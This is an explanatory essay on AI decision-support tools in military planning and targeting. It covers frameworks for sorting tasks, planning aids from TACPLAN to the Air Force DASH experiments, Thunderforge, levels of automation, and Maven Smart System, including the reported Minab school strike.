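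An unforeseen case is also harder to notice with a language model. The port model has no place to enter a beach, but a language model can usually produce a relevant answer about one. This is an advantage when the answer is good, but the wording of a bad answer may not reveal that the question went beyond what the model could handle.

Wood and colleagues argue that people should avoid the word "AI" in these debates as far as possible and name the particular system they mean. The older labels are also hard to tell apart in their own history of decision support. They describe early decision-support systems as relying on intricate decision trees, to which developers gradually added specialist knowledge. A writer of the 1980s might have called these programs expert systems. With machine learning, they say, developers then moved from writing rules to training systems on data.

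A criticism of one system may not apply to another. Clearview AI's program identifies people by comparing their faces with a large collection of pictures from the internet, so an important concern is whether it makes more mistakes with some ethnic groups. Primer's program transcribes, translates and summarises intercepted speech. It does not use the speaker's appearance, but it might flag a harmless local expression as suspicious if its developers trained it on too little of the dialect. A headquarters that tested both programs for "AI bias" with a single procedure would probably miss one of these problems.

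A single product can combine features of both kinds of system, so critics need to specify which part they mean. MetaConstellation, a data platform from the American company Palantir, uses machine-learning programs to detect objects in images and others to extract information from text. According to the company, it also notifies users when data meet rules they have set, and answers questions in plain English. In the older vocabulary, the notifications resemble a simple expert system, and the questions belong to the dialogue of a decision-support system.

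How an output is used matters as much as its source. Wood and colleagues point out that a program for processing intelligence and one for nominating targets can make the same mistake, but with much graver consequences for the one nominating targets. They deliberately focus more on systems than on particular deployments, although they acknowledge that context usually matters more to whether a use is permissible. They leave open what a headquarters should ask about a task before deciding how much of it to automate.

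### Sorting tasks by data and judgement

Avi Goldfarb, an economist, and Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, proposed a way of sorting tasks in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), an article on artificial intelligence in war. They treat machine learning as a cheap means of prediction, which in their sense includes filling in any missing information, such as what a photograph shows. A decision also needs data from which to predict, and judgement about what the possible outcomes are worth. As prediction becomes cheaper, the other two become more valuable. The article sorts military tasks by whether the data are good and whether the judgement is clear:

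| | Clear judgement | Difficult judgement |
|---|---|---|
| **Good data** | Automated decision-making | Human-machine teaming |
| **Poor data** | Premature automation | Human decision-making |

The 1971 grid crossed a single scale of structure with levels of management. Goldfarb and Lindsay in effect drop the levels and split structure in two. Mason and Mitroff's definition had already listed outcomes and their worth separately, but it classed a problem that lacked either as unstructured. Goldfarb and Lindsay distinguish between problems that lack the first and problems that lack the second, which call for different remedies.

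The scheme works well for an easy case, such as a depot ordering oil filters for tanks in peacetime, with years of records and known costs for running out or overstocking. The data are good and the judgement is clear, so a program can place the orders. The 1971 grid leads to the same conclusion. If war breaks out and the tanks start covering ten times their usual distance, the goal stays the same but the old records no longer predict demand. The task then moves into the box for premature automation, and the scheme traces the problem to the data. The depot can have a person set the orders until new records accumulate, or add the planned distances to the data.

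Choosing which woods to shell is harder to classify. In the example of the 100 woods, before the developers lowered the threshold, half of the program's 18 alerts were correct. Suppose that the enemy now sets out dummy guns in 20 of the 90 empty woods. The program flags 18 of those 20 woods, along with 7 of the other 70 empty woods and the same 9 real batteries. Now only 9 of its 34 alerts are correct, or about 26%. The enemy has roughly halved the share of alerts that are correct without changing the program, and the officers may not find out until they have shelled several dummies. Given the program's past accuracy, they would still have had reason to think the data were good.

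Goldfarb and Lindsay anticipate this kind of move, since they expect data and judgement to become targets in a conflict. The example raises a further difficulty, which is that the two halves of their scheme affect each other. Shelling a flagged wood is worthwhile on average if

chance of a battery × gain from hitting it > chance of no battery × cost of a wasted strike

With half the alerts correct, the brigade should fire as long as a wasted strike does less harm than a successful one does good. This may be obviously true for most of the woods. After the dummies appear, the harm has to be less than 9/25 of the good, or just over a third. The commander now needs a more exact estimate of that harm, including the shells used, the risk of revealing the brigade's guns and the danger to anyone living near the wood. Worse data have made the judgement harder, although neither the commander's values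 nor the woods have changed.

The scheme also provides no measure of how good data must be or how clear a judgement must be, so two officers could classify the same task differently. It rests on argument and examples, not on a trial of whether staffs that used it automated the right tasks. Its account of machine learning as prediction fits the classifier in the woods better than a language model. If a planner asks a language model how heavily to weigh a wasted strike, it can supply a figure with reasons. The figure may be sensible, but if the commander adopts it without discussion, the brigade has automated a judgement that the scheme leaves to people, and the staff may record it as data.

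## Structured and unstructured work in military planning

Goldfarb and Lindsay's scheme classifies whole tasks, but military planning involves dozens of smaller tasks, some much easier to automate than others. The U.S. Army's standard planning method, the military decision-making process, has seven steps: receipt of mission, mission analysis, course of action development, course of action analysis, course of action comparison, course of action approval, and orders production. Every step requires some judgement, and nearly every step also includes some work that can be done by following a procedure.

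### One mission in seven steps

Suppose the division has now decided that the brigade at the river will attack. At noon, the division orders the brigade to seize Hill 210, on the far bank, by 6 a.m. the next day, so that a second brigade can cross the bridge and continue along the road past the hill.

After receiving the mission, the staff gather maps and current figures on their units and divide up the time. The attack will take about three hours and has to start by 3 a.m., which leaves 15 hours. A headquarters, by an Army rule of thumb, uses a third of the available time and leaves the rest to its subordinates, so the brigade should issue its order by 5 p.m. A program could do this calculation and alert the battalions. The commander might still prefer to finish a rougher plan by 3 p.m. because the battalions need daylight to look at the river.

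In mission analysis, the staff work out what the order requires. Some of this is calculation. A column of 120 vehicles spaced 50 metres apart is 6 km long. At 20 km/h, the first vehicle reaches a river 30 km away in 90 minutes, and the last arrives 18 minutes later. A program can also mark which slopes are too steep for tanks and which parts of the riverbank are visible from a given hill.

The staff also have to understand the mission's purpose. The division wants the hill because enemy observers there can direct guns onto the bridge. If those observers move to the next ridge and can still see the bridge, taking the hill will no longer protect the second brigade, and a staff that has forgotten the purpose may not notice.

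The staff then develop two courses of action. The brigade could rush the existing bridge, or it could cross upstream on a floating bridge and attack the hill from the side. Planners traditionally look for three attackers to each defender in a prepared position, so the brigade would need six companies to attack the two on the hill. The multiplication is easy, but it treats a fresh company and an exhausted one as equal. Army doctrine requires courses of action to differ significantly from each other. A program could produce dozens of plans by moving the start time ten minutes at a time, but an officer would probably consider them all the same plan.

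Course of action analysis is a wargame. The staff talk through each plan as a series of actions, enemy reactions and counteractions. In this example, they estimate that rushing the bridge works well if the enemy stays put but badly if it counterattacks, because the whole brigade depends on one crossing:

| | Rush the bridge | Cross upstream |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of success if the enemy stays put** | 80% | 70% |
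| **Chance of success if the enemy counterattacks** | 20% | 50% |
| **Overall, with a 40% chance of a counterattack** | 56% | 62% |
| **Overall, with a 10% chance of a counterattack** | 74% | 68% |

A different plan becomes the better one when the chance of a counterattack passes 25%. A program can find this threshold instantly, but the intelligence officer has to judge what the enemy wants, and the enemy may be trying to mislead him.

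Staffs often compare the plans by scoring them against several criteria. If the bridge plan gets 5 for speed and 2 for protecting the force, and the upstream plan gets 2 and 4, the bridge plan wins by 7 to 6 with equal weights. If protection counts double, it loses by 9 to 10. The addition is simple, but the result depends on how the commander values time against casualties. A staff that already prefers one plan can also choose weights that favor it.

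The commander decides whether to approve one of the plans, reject both, or combine them by pretending to attack at the bridge while the main force crosses upstream. The commander also decides how much risk to accept.

Orders production returns to a fixed format, with paragraphs on the situation, the mission, its execution, sustainment, and command and signal. A program can fill in much of this and check that every unit has a task and that no two battalions are using the same road at once. But the paragraph on the commander's intent describes the result the commander wants, so that subordinates can act sensibly when the plan breaks down. A fluent draft will do harm if it describes a different result.

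### Planning aids from the 1980s to 2019

In January 1984, three colonels and three lieutenant colonels took part in two videotaped planning experiments at the Army War College. Andriole used the results to design TACPLAN, an aid for planning the defence of a corps, a formation of several divisions (*The Design and Development of an Intelligent Planning Aid*, 1986). He concluded that the officers worked from goals and broke them into smaller ones. TACPLAN would prompt a planner for judgements, link them to stored planning knowledge, and let the planner draw the plan on a map held on video disc.

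This design left much of the thinking to the planner. Andriole also wanted to add a "challenger" that would display alternatives and planning rules to call the plan into question, much as Woods wanted a machine to work like a member of staff. But Andriole defined decision-making narrowly, as a search for the best achievable action, and deliberately left out identifying the problem. He argued that nobody could build a useful support system without first understanding this core activity. In the brigade's case, an aid built on that definition could help find the best way to take the hill, but would be less help in deciding whether the hill still mattered.

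The experiments showed how six officers planned, but did not test whether TACPLAN improved their plans. Testing the aid at the War College was still a goal for the next phase. But Andriole had a good practical reason for starting with officers. He thought developers had built many earlier aids because the technology was available, and had alienated their intended users.

The Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) dealt with a more structured part of planning. American forces used it during the Gulf crisis of 1991 to plan and schedule transport. According to Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, DART handled up to 50,000 vehicles, people and items of cargo at a time, and produced plans in hours that would have taken weeks with older methods. DARPA, which had funded the work, said that DART alone more than repaid its thirty years of investment in artificial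 intelligence.

DARPA was judging its own programme, so its estimate of the return deserves some caution. The time saving is easier to believe, because transport planning is well suited to computers. Each load has an origin, a destination and a required date, and a schedule that puts two loads in the same space is plainly wrong. Commanders had already made the less structured decisions about which forces to send and for what purpose.

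Later researchers also tried to automate the earlier steps. For an Australian defence review, *A Review of Intelligent Decision Support Systems for Land Tactical Planning*, Coombs searched publications from 1981 to 2019, found 110 relevant reports and interviewed 15 researchers. He sorted the systems by planning task. He listed research prototypes but no ready-made products for analysing missions, predicting enemy courses of action or developing friendly ones. For analysing courses of action, he listed one proposed product. Only the category for scheduling tasks and prioritising targets included ready-made systems.

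That pattern fits the division between structured and unstructured work quite well, but it may have other causes. Coombs noted that hand-built systems need a well-defined problem, are expensive to develop and maintain, and depend on digitised data. The Australian combat teams he had in mind, each roughly the size of a company, planned two to six hours ahead with paper maps and mud models. Even an excellent program would be of little use to them if someone had to type in the whole situation first.

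Coombs also listed "combinatorial explosion", the growth in options that made the 20 bridges too much for any officer. It can also make checking every option too slow for a program. If each of ten companies can take any of five tasks at any of four start times, each company has 20 choices and there are about 10 trillion combinations. A program that checked a million combinations per second would need about four months.

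### The Air Force's DASH experiments

Recent programs can generate plans much faster than the prototypes Coombs reviewed. The U.S. Air Force has tested some of them in its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas. In each one, software developers work alongside battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation. AFRL's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* describes the first experiment, held in April 2025.

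The second, in July 2025, dealt with the fairly narrow problem of choosing the best available weapon for a target that someone had already identified. Six teams from industry and one from the military built the tools. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the machines made recommendations in under ten seconds and were about as accurate as people. Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem.

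Officials have given different figures for the gain in speed. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force, quoted in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, put it at roughly 8 seconds against 16 minutes, a factor of 120. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiments, spoke of a factor of 16. They may have been describing different tools or measurements. The machines were much faster by either figure, but neither figure is reliable enough to use in planning a headquarters.

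Claude also said that some of the machines' plans weren't completely viable. For example, a program might choose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. Expert systems are known for this kind of brittleness, and developers can fix such errors once they know about them. The Department of War describes a case where a single adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Until developers make such a correction, the same mistake may spoil dozens of options at once; at 70% validity, 90 options in a list of 300 are bad.

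The third experiment, in September 2025, moved on to whole courses of action. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, Henley (2026) reports that seven teams, again six from industry and one from the military, worked with American, Canadian and British operators in a simulated battle. Their tools had to combine routes, fuel, timing, risk and supporting forces. People took around 19 minutes to generate courses of action, and 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The machines took less than a minute, and the best of them reached 97%.

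This is a large difference, but it compares the best tool's score (97%) with people's typical performance (48%). Picking the best of several tools after the test tends to overstate how good it is. If seven tools each had a true rate of 90% and the Air Force judged 30 plans from each, the chance that at least one would score 97% or better would be about three in four. Luck of this kind could explain a few percentage points of the difference, but not all 49.

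The scenario may have made the people look worse than usual. It involved several services and kinds of warfare, and Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* notes that Air Force training doesn't typically cover such a problem. Crews who had practised it might have done much better. But crews are likely to face problems in war that they haven't practised, and help may be most useful then. Ohlund told Breaking Defense (2026) that the comparison came with plenty of caveats.

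Another difficulty is that the simulation used in September could not fully represent weather. Claude had given cloud as his example of what the tools missed in July. People added weather effects by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed, and Ohlund said weather wasn't a primary focus. The 97% score is therefore weak evidence that developers had fixed the kind of mistake Claude described.

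Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, was sceptical at first but came to trust the tools more. She described some of their outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. If people had to finish a plan before using it, the 19 minutes should be compared with the machine's time plus the time people spent finishing the plan. The machine could still be much faster. Henley doesn't report the finishing time or the number of plans judged, or explain how the judges decided which plans were viable.

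The Air Force continued the series in May 2026 with MASH, a larger experiment that combined software from the first three, as EIN Presswire's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* describes. In July, Host (2026) quoted Ohlund in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* as saying that the analysis was still under way but that early trends matched the previous gains in speed. Henley (2026) announced a further DASH in September, with a member of the Space Force leading the crew.

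### Thunderforge

Thunderforge applies similar technology at a higher level of command. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, gave Scale AI the prototype contract. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the product would combine Scale's software with Anduril's Lattice platform and Microsoft's language models, and would go first to the American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Defense One (2025) listed its intended uses as campaign development, resource allocation across a theatre, and strategic assessment. Much of this work is unstructured under the older frameworks.

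Thunderforge uses AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps towards a goal with little supervision. According to MeriTalk, these agents are meant to simulate wargames and refine proposed courses of action. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* reported that Indo-Pacific Command later prepared to use the system in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy.

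*Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest, relays a widely circulated report that planning teams completed mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with output of equal or higher quality. It attributes the test only to "a leading defense research organization." The use of control groups is a strength, since evidence on military decision support has often lacked them. But it is hard to give the result much weight without knowing who ran the test, how large the groups were or how they scored quality.

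Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored advertisement, applies the same percentage to all strategic and operational planning time, but mission analysis is only one of the seven steps. If it takes 90 minutes of the brigade's five hours, shortening it by 36% saves about 32 minutes, or 11% of the total. The whole process would become 36% shorter only if the other steps sped up as much.

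*Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026), an article on Scale AI's own site, describes a more ambitious aim. Agents would run thousands of simulations overnight to test assumptions and plans, then give the commander results weighted by probability. Repeating a simulation reduces the effect of chance. With 10,000 runs, the estimated success rate of the brigade's upstream crossing would probably be accurate to within one percentage point if the inputs were right. But if the staff had put the chance of a counterattack at 40% when it was closer to 10%, every run would share the error and the program would recommend the wrong plan. The simulations would help more if the agents varied that estimate and reported that the recommended plan changes at 25%.

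### How a generated plan gets its score

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026), a South Korean proposal, describes step by step how a program might produce and rank plans. It divides planning into four parts instead of seven steps: mission analysis, then the development, analysis and selection of courses of action. Earlier researchers had used language models to develop courses of action, notably in the 2024 system COA-GPT. Park and colleagues want to connect all four parts, using a different technique for each.

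A language model would read the order from higher headquarters and extract the assigned tasks, the purpose and any constraints. Other programs would process pictures, speech and sensor reports to keep a map of the enemy up to date. Simple rules would be enough for some tasks, such as marking out the area of operations. The system would guess the positions of unobserved units by combining the terrain with the enemy's doctrine, which might put artillery behind a ridge and command posts on high ground. The map would show observed units in solid lines and guesses in dashed ones so that a commander would not confuse them.

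The system would next generate several friendly plans and test each in a simulated battle against the enemy's most likely course of action. The scores for each plan would include the probability of success, the expected damage and the reliability of the estimate. The system would recommend the best plan and display the reasons for the choice, and a human commander would make the final decision.

The brigade's wargame shows a weakness in this method. The enemy has a 40% chance of counterattacking, so its most likely course is to stay put. If the program tested plans only against that course, rushing the bridge would score 80% and crossing upstream 70%, and it would recommend the bridge. When both possibilities are weighted by their likelihood, crossing upstream scores 62% and rushing the bridge 56%. Developers could correct this by testing each plan against several enemy actions, which the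 proposed system would already generate when predicting the enemy, but they would still need to estimate how likely each action is.

Park and colleagues propose training the simulation partly on past plans that experts considered best. This might capture unwritten tactical knowledge, but the simulation could also score a good plan too low because it is unusual. The map has the same problem, since an enemy who knows that the program predicts guns behind ridges can put them somewhere else.

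The proposal is most questionable on mission analysis. Park and colleagues say this step demands the highest precision because a mistake there leads to faulty plans. They also say the commander identifies implied tasks by judgement, yet they expect a language model to extract them from the order. A model could probably infer that seizing a hill across a river requires a crossing. It would have more trouble with a requirement that depends on something outside the order, such as a promise the division made to an ally.

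Ten companies have trillions of combinations open to them, so Park and colleagues go too far in claiming that current technology can generate all the possible courses of action. A program could generate a useful selection. Their proposed design is also untested, and they leave its validation by simulation to future work.

### Workable answers to the wrong question

Viability is close to feasibility, one of the three tests Johnson took from the Naval War College for judging a plan. People evidently produce many plans that fail this test, but a plan that passes may still be unsuitable because it would not achieve what the commander needs.

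Suppose a program finds a way to take Hill 210 by 5:30 a.m. with enough fuel, acceptable losses and a high chance of success. The plan includes scattering mines on the road beyond the bridge to block a counterattack. The brigade would meet its deadline and hold the hill, but the mines would also block the second brigade, which needs that road. The division's operation would fail even though the plan met every stated constraint.

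The staff can prevent this by adding a rule that the road must stay open. The program will then apply the rule every time, perhaps more dependably than a tired officer would. But the staff have to think of the rule first, and an order contains many such assumptions that nobody writes down because any experienced officer would know them. Human planners make the same kind of mistake, especially specialists who know only one part of the operation.

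A second kind of error, planning for a task that no longer serves its purpose, is harder to prevent with rules. If the enemy's observers have moved to the next ridge, all 300 plans on the list for taking Hill 210 are still viable, but none protects the bridge. The brigade needs to ask the division for a different task, which isn't an option on a list of ways to carry out the current one.

Judges in an experiment might catch both errors if they knew the purpose of the mission and scored the plans against it. Henley describes a course of action as a sequence that should match the commander's intent, so the DASH judges may have done this. But the organisers had set the problems, so the experiment could measure how well people and machines solved them and gave much less information about whether either would notice that the problem had changed.

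### Whether faster planning leaves more time for judgement

Supporters of these tools reply that people will notice more if machines do the routine work. Captain Dennis Williams, a Canadian participant in DASH, hoped that AI would free time for "the human aspects of warfare". Ohlund makes a similar argument in Siegel's *In the Seat* about officers who lack the authority to use space or cyber weapons themselves and so have to assemble options for a general. He wants computers to assemble those options.

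The reply is plausible for work that staffs used to do by hand. *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) describes software that experts built at U.S. Transportation Command during the 2026 war with Iran. *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (The Vanguard USA) reports that one tool summarized the past day's aircraft and cargo movements for the commander in about 15 seconds, a task that had taken people four to five hours. About half of the 33 tools remained in use. The figures come from the official in charge and have not been independently confirmed, but it is believable that the tool saved hours on a daily summary, and the staff could spend those hours on other work.

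Generating options is different because someone has to check them. If an officer has 20 minutes and needs four to examine each plan, she can examine five, whether the program has produced ten or 300. The program's ranking then determines which five she sees. Collins reports that the DASH systems ranked their recommendations by the situation and the commander's intent, so someone had to turn that intent into a score. A poor ranking could put the best plan at number 40, where she would not see it. The program might be more useful if it picked five plans that differ significantly from each other. Army doctrine already requires a staff's plans to differ in this way.

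Checking a plan is also demanding. Claude expected that a person would have to confirm that a plan was viable "for the foreseeable future". An officer who receives a finished plan has to work out the reasons for it, like the engineer in Woods's example who had to connect the last five wires. In experiments, even professional pilots have accepted poor routes that a computer suggested.

Commanders may also use the time saved to act sooner. The stated purpose of MASH was to make decisions faster than an adversary. If a program cuts an hour of planning to five minutes, the brigade can use the other 55 to reconsider the mission or to attack earlier. Attacking earlier gives the staff no extra time to think, though it may well be right, particularly if the enemy is about to reinforce the hill.

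Neither Henley nor the Department of War reports how the operators used the minutes they saved. To find out, researchers could run a trial in which two groups of staffs get the order to take Hill 210 and the same five hours, but only one group gets a plan generator. Halfway through, the researchers would move the enemy's observers to the next ridge, then count how many staffs in each group asked the division whether it still wanted the hill.

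## Recommendations and decisions during operations

During an operation, a staff may have only minutes to check a program's recommendation while the enemy keeps moving. The choices left to them in that time depend on how much of the decision the program has already made.

### Ten levels of automation

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a scale for this in 1978, and Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, apply it to military systems. In simplified wording, its levels are:

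1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto the action, then carries it out.
7. The computer acts, then informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only on request.
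9. The computer acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it.
10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

A brigade's fire support officer might have reports of 40 enemy sites but only enough shells for six. At level 2, the program shows her all 40, and she can filter out those beyond the guns' range. At level 3, it shows her only eight, and she is unlikely to catch a mistake among the 32 she can't see. The scale has no separate level for ranking, so a program that ranks all 40 sites is still at level 2. But if she has time to read only eight entries, the ranking narrows her options about as much as level 3 does. At level 4, the program proposes six sites, and she looks for reasons to reject them instead of choosing targets herself.

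According to Cummings and colleagues, a low level of automation can overload people with routine work, while a high level can erode their skills and make it hard for them to take over when something fails. Military users who tried two displays for assigning missiles found that one took too much work and the other gave too little detail.

The step from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens when the person does nothing. If the program proposes 30 attacks in an hour, 24 of them sound and six mistaken, and the officer can check only ten, the 20 she never reaches will include about 16 sound attacks and four mistaken ones. At level 5, none of the 20 goes ahead, so the brigade loses 16 useful attacks. At level 6 all 20 go ahead, including the four mistakes. A ship under missile attack may have good reason to accept level 6, because waiting could sink it. The argument is much weaker for a parked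 vehicle that will still be there in an hour. (The Patriot air-defence system offers both modes, with about 15 seconds for a veto in the automatic one.)

A single level of automation can't describe a whole system, however. Cummings and colleagues cite a proposal by Raja Parasuraman and others to divide a task into four stages, which are gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out, and to give each its own level. A system might gather and analyse reports with almost no human help and still require a person to approve every strike. It would then be true that a human makes the final decision, but that would describe only one of the four stages.

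### From sensor report to approval

In another invented case, the brigade holds Hill 210, and the second brigade will start crossing the bridge in half an hour. A drone films a vehicle beside a farmhouse a few kilometres away.

| Step | What happens | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| **Detection** | A classifier labels the vehicle a rocket launcher | Classification |
| **Identification** | Software compares its position with radio intercepts and the record of the site | Matching |
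| **Legal status** | Officers decide whether the evidence makes it a lawful target | Legal judgement |
| **Value** | They decide whether destroying it would help the operation | Judgement of military value |
| **Weapon** | A program lists what could hit it, and how soon | Matching |
| **Expected harm** | A program estimates civilian deaths for each weapon | Calculation |
| **Proportionality** | The commander decides whether that harm would be excessive | Legal and moral judgement |
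| **Approval** | The commander decides whether to attack now, wait or leave it alone | Judgement of consequence |

Classification and matching are the easiest steps to automate, but they can include a judgement that nobody notices. The howitzers could fire in three minutes, and the program estimates that they would kill six civilians. An aircraft with a smaller bomb would take 12 minutes and would probably kill one. If the program sorts weapons by time to strike, the howitzers come first. Whether the nine minutes matter depends on how long the launcher's crew needs to prepare. If they need 20 minutes, the brigade loses nothing by waiting for the aircraft, but if they need five, the rockets may hit the bridge before the aircraft arrives.

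International humanitarian law requires armed forces to take all feasible precautions to avoid harming civilians, so speed can't be the only criterion for choosing a weapon. The law also forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. A program can estimate the six deaths, but a person has to weigh them against the safety of the bridge.

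The steps are harder to tell apart when a program combines them. The International Committee of the Red Cross gives two examples in its observations on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel. One program classifies a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle. Another identifies it as an enemy tank with 85% confidence, assesses it as a threat, and recommends long-range artillery. An officer who receives the second output has to accept or reject the classification, the threat assessment and the choice of weapon at once.

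Confidence in the label can also make the whole recommendation look more reliable than it is. If the label, the record of the site and the estimate of who is in the farmhouse each have a 90% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is about 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

### What Maven Smart System does

Maven Smart System is the American armed forces' main software for this kind of work. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main contractor. The fullest public account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. It draws on Palantir's unpublished documentation, public demonstrations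 and a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

The system puts satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. In 2024 the version at Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, used 179 sources of data. Classifiers mark possible targets with a yellow box, and analysts can confirm or correct the labels. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a user selects a marked target and compares the available aircraft or weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, and the program can rank these options. The user then orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

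In these demonstrations, the choice of weapon is at about level 3 or 4 on the ten-level scale, since the program ranks or recommends options and the user decides. Information gathering is much more automated because there are too many images for people to review. A satellite company told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images, so keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts.

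The best-known figure for Maven's efficiency gains comes from exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the cell for urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the result as a hundredfold cut in the time needed for accurate targeting. But the factor probably refers to staff, since 2,000 divided by 20 is 100 and the assessment found that the smaller cell matched the larger one's performance.

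The figure may overstate even the saving in staff. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, recalled that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If software did all the collecting but none of the analysis, the work would still take about 60 of the original 2,000 people, not 20. The rest of the cut could come from automated analysis, or from not counting people who now support Maven from elsewhere, such as those who train its classifiers. An exercise is also easier than a war, because its organisers know where the targets are.

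CSIS says that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour or judgement. It cites no measurement of either.

Maven also includes language models that let users question the data in ordinary English and can suggest courses of action. An official told Manson that the language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image classifiers. Nobody has published the measurements behind these figures. The model was Claude, from the American company Anthropic, until a 2026 dispute over contract terms. Anthropic refused to allow "any lawful use" and wanted to keep its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, which obliges contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, and Anthropic went to court. A new model may answer the same question differently, so a staff that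 has learned one model's weaknesses would have to learn those of its replacement.

### Maven in the war against Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States began Operation Epic Fury, an air and missile campaign against Iran. Senior American officials said the Pentagon used Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. Officials counted more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). In September Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave a total of 13,000 in 38 days (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), or about 340 a day.

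These numbers don't show that people approved targets without looking at them. Giving each of the first day's targets ten minutes of one officer's time would take 167 hours, or seven officers on duty around the clock. Planners may also have reviewed many of the targets before the war. The numbers also don't show how many targets were correct, or what destroying them achieved. Defense One (2026) criticised the use of Maven for favouring tactics over strategy, with nothing to connect the targets to the aims of the war. Older writers on decision support would call 13,000 strikes in 38 days a measure of efficiency. NDTV reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war.

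One of the first day's targets was an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Two Tomahawk missiles hit it and killed 123 children, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which summarises a Bloomberg report on the Pentagon's internal inquiry. A UN-backed fact-finding mission put the total dead at more than 150 and found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime.

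The site had once been part of a military compound, and the main American database still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. For years, satellite images had shown walls, separate entrances and a playground. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which also relies on Bloomberg, says that an analyst noticed some of these changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system with no link to that database.

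Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. They also blamed cuts to the staff who worked on protecting civilians, and an order for an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to finalize the targets. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the error. After the attack, the company built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind each target. The Pentagon has not published the inquiry, so these details come from unnamed officials. No available account shows that a program chose the school by itself.

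If the accounts are right, the main failure was in matching the site to its record, which looks like a clerical step. The mistake would have distorted the assessments that followed. A commander who believes that a building belongs to the Revolutionary Guard will give it some military value, and a program that has no record of a school will predict few civilian deaths. With those inputs, a commander could have weighed proportionality carefully and still approved the strike.

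The military's use of Maven kept growing. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official speaking at a conference covered in Harper's *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* (2026). In a March memo, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg directed officials to make it a program of record, with stable funding, by the end of the fiscal year in September. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every regional combatant command was already using it that month. A new licence opened Maven to the whole Marine Corps from 1 October, and the Coast Guard included it in its modernisation plans in November (Harper, 2026).

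The Pentagon office that runs Maven changed its name to the Super Intelligence Office in November, but ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports no change to the office's programs. NATO bought a version of Maven for its military headquarters in 2025 and declared it fully operational in June 2026. Germany and France have not adopted Maven for their own forces, according to TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*, a Polish report based on Reuters.

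### Gospel and Lavender

In Gaza, the Israeli army used two decision-support systems, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and search large databases of suspected combatants. Early reports said that Lavender produced possible targets and that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike, but Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong. In their view, the army's use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that its commanders were willing to accept, in other words Israel's rules of engagement.

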